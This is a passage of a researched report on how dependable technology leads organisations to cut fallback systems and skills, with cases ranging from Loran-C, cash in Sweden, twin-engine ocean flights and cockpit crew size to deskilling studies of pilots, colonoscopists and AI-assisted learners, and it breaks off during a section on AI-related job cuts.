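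Officials had been warned for years that GPS could be jammed, so a belief that it could not fail does not explain why they closed Loran. Each agency reported that it had adequate backups of its own, but Parkinson and colleagues found that no agency was responsible for the need they shared. FPRI calls Loran "an orphan", without contractors or members of Congress to defend it. Manufacturers and users would not invest in eLoran receivers while the government remained undecided about the system, and the government then cited the small number of users as a reason to close it.

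Congress required two certifications before the Loran-C shutdown, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010). The Coast Guard had to certify that the shutdown would not harm maritime safety, and Homeland Security had to certify that GPS did not need Loran's infrastructure as a backup. Because the Coast Guard is part of Homeland Security, both certifications came from the department that would save money from the shutdown.

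### Jamming, and plans for a new backup

In January 2022, a transmitter near Denver accidentally interfered with GPS for 33 hours. The Space Review reports that the disruption extended 50 nautical miles from Denver's airport and reached aircraft as high as 36,000 feet. A second disruption affected Dallas–Fort Worth nine months later. GAO's *GPS Disruptions* counts 196 potential incidents across American transport between January 2020 and May 2022, though GAO considers the data incomplete.

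Aircraft had other ways to navigate, partly because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had treated its own old system differently. The agency had about 900 radio beacons, called VORs, which GPS had made largely unnecessary. It planned to close about a third and keep enough for an aircraft that lost GPS to reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. The FAA would have to manage any aircraft left without navigation, so it had a direct reason to keep paying for the beacons.

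Jamming is much more common in northern Europe. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) describes one such disruption on 9 November 2026. Later that month a Finnair flight to Kuopio had to break off its approach, but it changed runway and still landed on time (Katola, 2026, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*). Finnair had much more trouble in 2024 at Tartu in Estonia, where the approaches in use depended on GPS. It suspended its flights there for a month while the airport introduced an approach that worked without satellites.

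The United States has spent more than a decade planning to replace Loran. RNTF, a group that campaigns for GPS backup, reported in *US to Build eLoran Timing, then Navigation Network to Complement GPS Timing* (2015) that officials told Congress in December 2015 they were working on an eLoran timing service. A 2018 law required a land-based timing system within two years, but only if Congress provided the money. RNTF's *DOT report* (2021) says the Transportation Department changed its approach and recommended several complementary technologies instead of one national system. Volpe Center's *Executing Rapid Phase of the U.S. DOT Complementary Positioning, Navigation, and Timing* (2026) reports that the department awarded just over $7 million to nine suppliers in 2024 and finished testing their products in June 2025.

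The United States still had no national ground-based backup in December 2026. The communications regulator was reviewing a proposal from NextNav, according to Keith's *Fire Chiefs Reverse Opposition to NextNav Proposal, Urge FCC to Continue Review* (2026). RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) quotes a defence official's remark in October about "ground-based GPS" at military sites, but RNTF could not find out whether civilians could use it. RNTF also acknowledges that interference has not yet become a huge problem in the country, which helps explain the slow progress.

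Britain has moved further towards building a backup. It ended its eLoran navigation trial in 2015, after neighbouring countries decided to turn off the stations the trial relied on. The UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* (November 2025) announces £71 million to begin work on a national eLoran system, and estimates that losing satellite navigation for 24 hours would cost £1.4 billion. RNTF's *UK MOD moving on eLoran* (2026) reports a separate two-year Ministry of Defence contract for an eLoran-based system that could be deployed rapidly anywhere in the world. The government intended to start awarding contracts for the national system in the 2026/27 financial year, so that backup did not yet exist either.

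### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy gave up a much cheaper backup, celestial navigation. A navigator measures the angle between a star and the horizon with a sextant, notes the exact time and uses tables to work out the ship's position. The method works only in clear weather and is usually accurate to a mile or two, while GPS is accurate to within metres. In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn the full method, and training elsewhere in the Navy had largely ended by 2006. This saved mostly classroom time, which the academy could use to teach electronic navigation.

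The Navy brought back celestial navigation training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Academy students in 2015 because it was worried about jamming and cyberattacks. No known accident had forced the change. The training was easy to restore because international licensing rules still required officers on ocean-going merchant ships to learn celestial navigation, so textbooks and teachers were available. The new Academy course included only a few hours on the subject. That is enough to explain the method, but an officer who has to rely on it in an emergency would need regular practice.

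The Navy's decision to stop teaching celestial navigation fits the premise about reliability better than the end of Loran does. GPS worked so well that officers seldom needed a sextant, and the lessons came to seem a poor use of time. The decision to resume them fits less well with the claim that organisations decide how much backup to keep based on the failures they have seen, because the Navy was responding to a threat that had not yet harmed it.

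### Cash in Sweden and Norway

Cash use in Sweden fell without anyone deciding to abolish cash. Customers found cards and the phone app Swish more convenient, and banks and shops then saved money by handling less cash. In surveys by the Riksbank, the central bank, the share of people who had used cash for their latest purchase fell from 39% in 2010 to 13% in 2018. By then about half of bank branches no longer handled cash, and shops could legally refuse it. The change also had safety benefits, with bank robberies falling from 110 in 2008 to 16 in 2011.

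This decline in cash use can cause further decline. Counting machines, armoured vans and cash depots cost nearly as much to run when few people use cash, so the cost of each cash payment rises as use falls. More banks and shops then stop handling cash, which makes it less useful to people who still carry it. The Riksbank made this worse for a time by closing cash depots of its own.

Sweden began to reverse course before any national payment failure. Since 2021 its largest banks have had to provide cash services across the country, so that no more than 0.3% of the population lives over 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw money. A 2023 law gave the Riksbank wider responsibility for the cash supply. In December 2024 a government inquiry proposed that some businesses and public bodies should have to accept cash, and the Riksbank urged the government to adopt the proposal. Sweden acted partly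 out of concern for people who cannot use digital payments and, after Russia invaded Ukraine, partly out of worry about sabotage.

Norwegians kept a legal right to pay in cash as cash use fell, but many shops ignored it because the law was unclear and had no effective penalty. By the early 2020s people used cash for only about 3% of purchases in shops. Since October 2024 a clearer law has required most staffed shops to accept cash for purchases up to 20,000 kroner, and shops that refuse can be fined. Norway had already told banks in 2018 to prepare for higher demand for cash if electronic payments failed. The total cost of these measures is hard to calculate because banks and shops bear most of it.

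In July 2021 a cyberattack on a software supplier disabled the tills of the Swedish supermarket chain Coop, which closed about 800 shops. Cash would not have helped, because staff could not ring up purchases however customers wanted to pay. Some branches reopened by letting people scan and pay with their phones. Cash is useful when card networks fail but tills still work, or when shop staff are ready to add up prices by hand. The Riksbank has worked with the payments industry to let people buy food, medicine and fuel by card when communications are down, with a target date of 1 July 2026. Offline cards may be a cheaper backup than cash for a short network failure, but they still need working terminals and electricity.

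### Crossing oceans on two engines

Aviation regulators have let airlines give up backup only after the airlines met conditions. Because piston engines often failed, American rules from 1953 generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight, on one engine, of a suitable airport. Airlines therefore used aircraft with three or four engines on most ocean routes. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA began to permit twin-engine flights up to 120 minutes from an airport under rules called ETOPS. It extended the limit to 180 minutes in 1988 and later raised it again. Airlines saved fuel and had fewer engines to maintain.

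The permitted distance depends partly on how often engines of that type shut down in flight. If each engine shuts down at an average rate of r per hour and the diversion takes y hours, then once one engine has failed, the chance that the other fails before landing is about r × y. Either engine can fail first, so the risk of losing both is about 2r²y per hour of flight.

| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing the second engine during a diversion | Both engines lost, if failures are independent |
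|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 100 million flight hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 | Once in 420 million flight hours |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 18,000 | Once in 900 million flight hours |

Under these limits, aircraft become safer as well as cheaper to run. When the permitted diversion rises from 120 to 180 minutes, the maximum risk of losing both engines falls by about three-quarters. By contrast, the planner in the earlier 100-plant example used all of the improvement in reliability to reduce backup.

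The limits also work because regulators can check them. Double failures are too rare to measure directly, but single shutdowns are common enough to count. A fleet needs about 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown to show at 95% confidence that an engine meets the 180-minute limit. Twenty busy twin-jets can fly that in a year. An airline normally had to operate for a year at 120 minutes before moving to 180. The FAA later accepted intensive testing as a substitute and approved the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes when it entered service in 1995.

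The calculation assumes that engines fail independently, but sometimes they don't. In 2001 an Air Transat twin-jet leaked fuel over the Atlantic until both engines stopped, then glided to the Azores. All 306 people on board survived. Extra engines offer little protection against failures with a shared cause. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747, and in 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil from all three engines because mechanics had left off seals. Airlines therefore gave up less protection by using fewer engines than the number of engines suggests.

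ETOPS has other requirements that address shared failures. It limits when the same mechanic can work on both engines during one maintenance visit, and it requires cargo fire protection that lasts for the whole diversion. An American airline whose engine shutdown rate exceeds a set limit must look for common causes and report to the FAA. Regulators can also withdraw permission. In 2018 they cut the diversion limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140 because compressor blades in their Rolls-Royce engines were cracking. If one engine shut down, the other might also fail while running at high power.

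No airliner is known to have been lost on an extended flight because both engines failed for unrelated reasons. However, the cautious 60-minute rule lasted for decades after jets had made it unnecessarily strict for many routes.

### From five people in the cockpit to two

Long-distance airliners in the 1940s often carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Clear voice radio replaced the radio operator, and inertial navigation, which tracks an aircraft's own movements, later replaced the navigator. By the early 1980s computers could monitor the engines, fuel and electrical systems well enough to replace the flight engineer.

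Pilots' unions opposed that last change, and President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute. It concluded in 1981 that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets, and that a third crew member would not make them safer. Regulators assessed the workload in each new cockpit, including during equipment failures, but did not set a failure rate as they did for engines. Fatal accidents per flight have since fallen greatly. This makes it unlikely that removing the engineer did great harm, but it does not prove the change was harmless, because better aircraft, training and air traffic control account for much of the fall.

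A larger crew can still help in an unusual emergency. When an engine on a Qantas A380 exploded in 2010, the aircraft happened to have five pilots in the cockpit because two captains were there for checks and training. They needed about 50 minutes to work through the warnings before preparing to land. Two pilots might have managed, but each would have had much more to do. Airlines would have to pay for extra crew on millions of uneventful flights to have them on a flight like this one.

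Manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights now carry one or two relief pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and airlines could save some of those salaries. *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), prepared for the European regulator, EASA, examined whether this would be at least as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The research could not sufficiently demonstrate that it would be with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

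AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the main risks of leaving one pilot at the controls were illness, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of a colleague to catch mistakes. On a Lufthansa flight in February 2024, the co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and the aircraft flew for about ten minutes with nobody at the controls. The autopilot kept it stable until the captain got back into the cockpit. A sleeping colleague might take longer to notice and understand the situation, and both pilots may be out of practice at flying by hand.

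EASA has not permanently ruled out reduced-crew operations, despite AFM.aero's headline. It wants more research and better cockpit technology, and had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts that automation can ever make up for the missing pilot. Its members' jobs are at stake, but EASA's researchers reached the same conclusion about present technology.

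### What separates safe cuts from late reversals

Three conditions might explain why some of these reductions went better than others: a measured failure threshold, a regulator that could refuse them, and an owner paid to keep the old system.

| Case | Measured threshold | Independent body able to refuse | Owner paid to keep the old system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loran-C | None | No | No, after 2010 | No national replacement by December 2026 |
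| FAA radio beacons | Coverage, not failures | No | Yes | Smaller network kept |
| Star navigation | None | No | No | Navy restored training |
| Cash in Sweden | None | No, until the 2021 law | No | Law now protects some services |
| Cash in Norway | None | Right to pay cash, rarely enforced before 2024 | No | Stronger law |
| Fewer engines over oceans | Engine shutdown rate | Yes | No | Safe reduction |
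| Three crew to two | Workload tests, no failure rate | Yes | No | Apparently safe reduction |
| One pilot in cruise | Safety equal to two pilots | Yes | No | Second pilot kept so far |

Having a regulator that can refuse a reduction fits the results best. Regulators oversaw both safe reductions, but only the engine rules used a measured failure rate. In Loran's case, Congress asked the right question about backup but let the department with the budget answer it. Norway's experience suggests that a rule also needs enforcement. The effect of paying for the old system is harder to judge because the beacons are the only clear example here.

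Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions from those of everything else that makes aviation unusual. Crashes are visible, investigators publish their causes, and an airline that has a crash may lose its customers. A GPS outage, by contrast, mostly harms people who had no part in the decision to close Loran. Engine shutdowns are also much easier to count than bad decisions by an AI system, so a regulator that wanted an equivalent of ETOPS for AI would first have to define failure.

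Only the Navy's case closely matches the premise that reliability itself leads people to dismantle the fallback. Loran came to look redundant mainly because GPS was more accurate and more widely used, and cash declined because other payments were more convenient. In all three cases, though, few people defended the old method once its replacement worked well on ordinary days. AI could have the same effect by being cheaper or faster, even before it becomes very reliable.

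The reversals were easiest where part of the old system had survived. The Navy could draw on methods that merchant officers still used, and Swedish banks still had cash machines and depots. Congress tried to preserve what was left of Loran in 2014 by restricting the dismantling of its stations, according to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, a US government page. By then the signal had been off for four years, and anyone who wanted to use it again would have needed a new receiver.

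## How standby staff lose the skills to take over

Lost skills are harder to see than closed Loran stations or Swedish bank branches that stopped handling cash. A dispatcher who can no longer work from paper cards still appears on the rota, and the organisation still counts that post as part of its fallback.

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how people who supervise industrial processes could lose the skills they need to take over. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

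### Less practice, poor watching and harder cases

Operators practise less when the machine does the routine work. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. The output then swings around its target, and the operator can't easily tell whether a fault or their own clumsy control is causing the swings. Their understanding of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often.

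Operators who aren't running a process also lack an up-to-date picture of it. In manually run plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but operators who take over from a failed computer don't get that time.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings helps little, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can, the operator can judge only whether those decisions look acceptable.

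An operator whose skills have declined usually has to take manual control when something unusual has happened, and handling it requires more skill than normal operation.

### How higher reliability makes this worse

Standby staff get practice when the system fails, so a more reliable system gives them less of it. Suppose a dispatcher works a quarter of all shifts over a ten-year career and the dispatch AI fails at random. If it fails once a year on average, the dispatcher has an 8% chance of never having to take over. If it fails once in ten years, the chance is 78%.

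People also become worse at spotting failures as failures become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and become more inclined to say that nothing is there.

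Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe spent nine months slipping 50 mammograms showing cancer into a clinic's ordinary work, where cancer was rare. Radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half the cases were cancer, they missed 12%.

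A higher miss rate can still mean fewer misses in total. At Wolfe's rates, searchers viewing 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 tools when tools are common and three of ten when they are rare. A supervisor of a very reliable AI might likewise miss a larger share of its errors but fewer errors overall.

More reliable AI can also leave staff with harder cases. If a system passes on only the cases it cannot handle, each improvement removes the easiest of them. But in a complete outage, staff receive the easy cases as well, and the problem becomes the number of cases they have to handle.

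Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Managers will be tempted to spend less on it instead, because training for an event that almost never happens is easy to postpone.

### What experiments on automation found

Human-factors researchers call one version of this idea the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The hypothesis is that more automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that some of them published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. These might range from highlighting relevant information, at the low end, to choosing an action and carrying it out.

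The meta-analysis supported both halves of the prediction. Across 16 experiments, the degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with routine performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the nine experiments that also tested people after the automation broke down, the average correlation with their performance at that point was −0.34. The trade-off looked much sharper where automation went beyond interpreting information to recommending or choosing actions. There the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure appears to come from only two experiments.

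These numbers show the direction of the effect but not its size, because the researchers ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. Most participants were students. The experiments varied how much the automation did, which is different from how often it failed. They mainly measured what happens when people stop following a task closely and suddenly have to resume it, and they could not measure the effects of years of lost practice.

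*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested whether more automation worsens licensed nuclear operators' response to failures. Crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a power plant control room. More automation did not worsen their response, and their awareness of the situation improved. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex systems, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

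Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear study tested how crews handled a failed valve in the plant, not a failure of the automation. The automation, which helped crews follow procedures, kept working throughout, and a good assistant might well help a crew deal with a plant fault. The awareness test asked which readings mattered, not what they currently were. Each condition also had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings of how far automation had taken them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack prediction.

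The reply makes a persuasive case that the broken valve is a poor stand-in for the loss of the automation itself. But the effect still lacks strong support among experienced crews in realistic conditions, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is an open question.

Simpler automation may help people cope when more advanced automation fails. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes an air traffic control simulation in which participants used a more advanced form of automation and a tool that highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. The findings suggest that keeping the highlighting could help when the advanced automation fails, but could do harm if the highlighting fails too, because participants relied on it to direct their attention. Similarly, a simpler electronic map kept in reserve could help dispatchers when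 an AI dispatch service fails, but could do harm if the map fails too.

### Pilots kept their hands and lost their place

Airline pilots have supervised automation for years. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the automation on, then without the autopilot, and then without the computer's guidance as well. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the researchers counted the tasks in which pilots strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

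The pilots, even those who said they seldom practised, could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks normally left to the automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots must build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

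Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these thinking tasks. Staying mentally involved may therefore preserve some skill even when the computer does the work. But a weaker grasp of the flight may also make it harder for pilots to stay interested. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

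Hand-flying skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. This is compatible with Casner and colleagues' finding that hand control was mostly intact, since a more demanding test of precision could still reveal differences between pilots who practise often and those who do not.

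The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 involved both kinds of skill. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew had already pulled the nose up, and they never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. All 228 people on board died. French investigators pointed to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. One accident cannot show how common such lapses are. Automation has also helped make airline crashes very rare.

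### Polish doctors after the arrival of AI

The most discussed evidence on AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge their performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on.

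Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
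|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the estimate. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, though the study was too small to show much about the most dangerous growths.

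Something other than AI may have caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, and busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

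The bottom row of the table adds to this doubt. Randomised trials have found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points, so doctors using it should have found adenomas in well over 28.4% of patients, but they found them in only 25.3%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

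Even if AI caused the drop, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. The doctors were still doing almost half their examinations without the software, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them, and another in which doctors found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. A doctor who is used to waiting for a marker on the screen might recover quickly once the software is permanently removed.

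A Norwegian trial fits that idea. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
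| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group became significantly worse. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, but their results afterwards were about the same as at the start, once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it.

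The Norwegian trial is larger, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Its margin of error would allow a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience over roughly two years, which could have hidden a loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, has the same problem. It found no decline in detection without AI, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring.

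*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and two colleagues describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, in a reply printed after a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They want trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI in a planned order. For now, the colonoscopy evidence is a reason to measure doctors' unaided performance, but it is too weak to justify assuming that skills are declining across medicine.

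### Skills that newcomers never learn

An experienced doctor who has become inattentive still knows what an adenoma looks like. Refresher practice can restore a faded skill, usually faster than the person first learned it, but it can't supply a skill the person never had. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

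Ordinary staff turnover can erode these skills without anyone noticing. Suppose a dispatch room switches to AI and replaces 10% of its staff each year with people who have never dispatched by hand. After seven years, fewer than half the staff have ever done it. After 20 years, only 12% have, although the room has been fully staffed throughout. The loss comes sooner if employers also hire fewer juniors.

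Whether newcomers learn less with AI seems to depend on how they use it. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received suggestions from an AI assistant. With its help, agents with two months' experience did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six. When the assistant was down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before its introduction, so they had apparently learned something from its suggestions.

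Experiments that measure learning directly are less encouraging. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than students without one, but 17% worse on an exam that both groups took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

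Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asking 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and they did not finish significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who let it write the code. The quiz came straight after a single session, so it doesn't measure how programmers' skills change over several years.

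The support agents may have learned because they read suggestions and then wrote their own replies to customers, whereas many of the students and programmers could hand over the whole problem. An AI dispatch system that takes the call, judges its urgency and sends the crew would leave a trainee even less to learn from.

The older research on automation also may not apply to this group. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that the lumberjack effect was found in studies of trained operators in narrow jobs. Nearly a billion people now use generative AI, most without training in supervising it. Pak considers it an open question whether they will show the same effect, a stronger one or something different.

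### How much practice keeps a skill alive

No single interval suits every skill. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Winfred Arthur and colleagues, 1998) combined 53 studies of people who had stopped practising. They lost almost no skill within a day of training but 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, when the average person would perform worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. Skill at thinking tasks declined more than skill at physical ones, as it did among Casner's pilots. Many of the studies used laboratory tasks that people had only recently learned, so someone with 20 years' experience would probably lose less.

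CPR training provides some of the clearest evidence on how often people need to practise a skill, because a mannequin can measure each chest compression. In *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills* (2019), Robert Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise at different intervals and tested them after a year.

| Practice interval | Staff who performed excellent CPR after a year |
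|---|---|
| Monthly | 58% |
| Every three months | 26% |
| Every six months | 21% |
| Yearly | 15% |

"Excellent" was a demanding standard, and many who missed it would still have given a patient some chance. But an organisation that trained its staff once a year could truthfully record everyone as up to date when only about one in seven could meet that standard.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A crude simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Because no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

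Practice also takes paid staff time. If each of 40 dispatchers spent one eight-hour shift a month working by hand in a training room, the service would need 3,840 hours of cover a year, or a little over two full-time posts. This cost doesn't shrink as the AI improves, so the break-even calculation applies to skills much as it does to staff.

### Which skills can safely go

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who stop scanning every frame for adenomas can focus on other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilot. They think it becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong.

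The colonoscopy figures show how this trade-off could benefit patients overall. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points when it is on, as in the trials, and relying on it lowers the rate by six points when it is off, as in Poland. Patients as a group are then better off if the AI is available more than about 43% of the time. If Budzyń and colleagues are right that the trials compared AI with doctors whose detection rate had already fallen six points, its true benefit is only about two points and the threshold rises to about 75%. Software that works nearly every day exceeds both thresholds. It would leave patients worse off overall only if doctors using AI now find less than they used to find alone, as the Polish figure of 25.3% might suggest.

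A short outage also does little harm here, because a clinic can postpone routine examinations until the software returns. Unaided skill matters more when the AI is running but misses something. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that AI has improved the detection of adenomas but not of serrated polyps, which can also lead to cancer. A doctor who looks only where the software points would routinely miss the serrated polyps it fails to flag, and an outage would not reveal the problem.

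People no longer need to do long division by hand, because a broken calculator is easy to replace and the sum can usually wait. An ambulance service can use the same two criteria to decide which skills its staff must keep. Dispatchers don't need to memorise the city's streets if they have maps that work without the network, but they still need to be able to question a frightened caller and recognise a cardiac arrest, because the patient may die before the software comes back.

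## What employers have cut because of AI, and what they have restored

Those skills are useful only while a service employs people who have them or can find such people quickly. AI has clearly displaced some of these people, but the best-known figures come from companies that sell services to employers, and none of those figures directly measures lost fallback capacity.

Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to executives and technology suppliers, surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025. Only 20% had reduced the number of customer-service agents because of AI. Most of the others reported steady headcount while serving more customers. The 20% figure counts each leader equally, however many jobs they cut, so it doesn't measure total job losses.

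A service can keep all its staff and still have less fallback capacity than it needs. Suppose 100 agents used to answer 10,000 queries a week, and the same 100 now work alongside an AI that answers another 5,000. If the AI stops, the agents can handle only two-thirds of the queries.

The most widely quoted count of AI job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help departing staff find new work. US employers cited AI in 142,393 announced job cuts between January and November 2026, about 21% of the total, and in 214,218 since 2023, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41% from the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). For scale, US employers have roughly 160 million people on their payrolls and lay off or dismiss about 1.7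 million in an ordinary month.

### What a count of job cuts can show

Challenger records the reasons employers give, and employers have some incentive to name AI because investors may prefer hearing about automation to hearing about falling sales. The research firm Forrester calls this "AI washing". In *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that labour data did not show AI replacing workers en masse.

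The monthly figures also depend heavily on a few large announcements. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May, according to CME Group, but only 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Some of these cuts are years away and may never happen. Procter & Gamble, for example, gave AI as one reason for a plan to cut between 20% and 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030.

A job cut reduces fallback capacity only if the person who left could have taken over the work during a failure. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. If a claims system failed after a hurricane, an insurer would need experienced claims handlers, not former advertising writers. Challenger's totals don't distinguish between these jobs. They also leave out posts that employers quietly stop filling, so the loss of fallback capacity could be much smaller or larger than the totals suggest.

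### Employers that changed course

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports, but the Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. Calls had gone up, and managers were rostering overtime and putting team leaders back on the phones, according to The Market Online.

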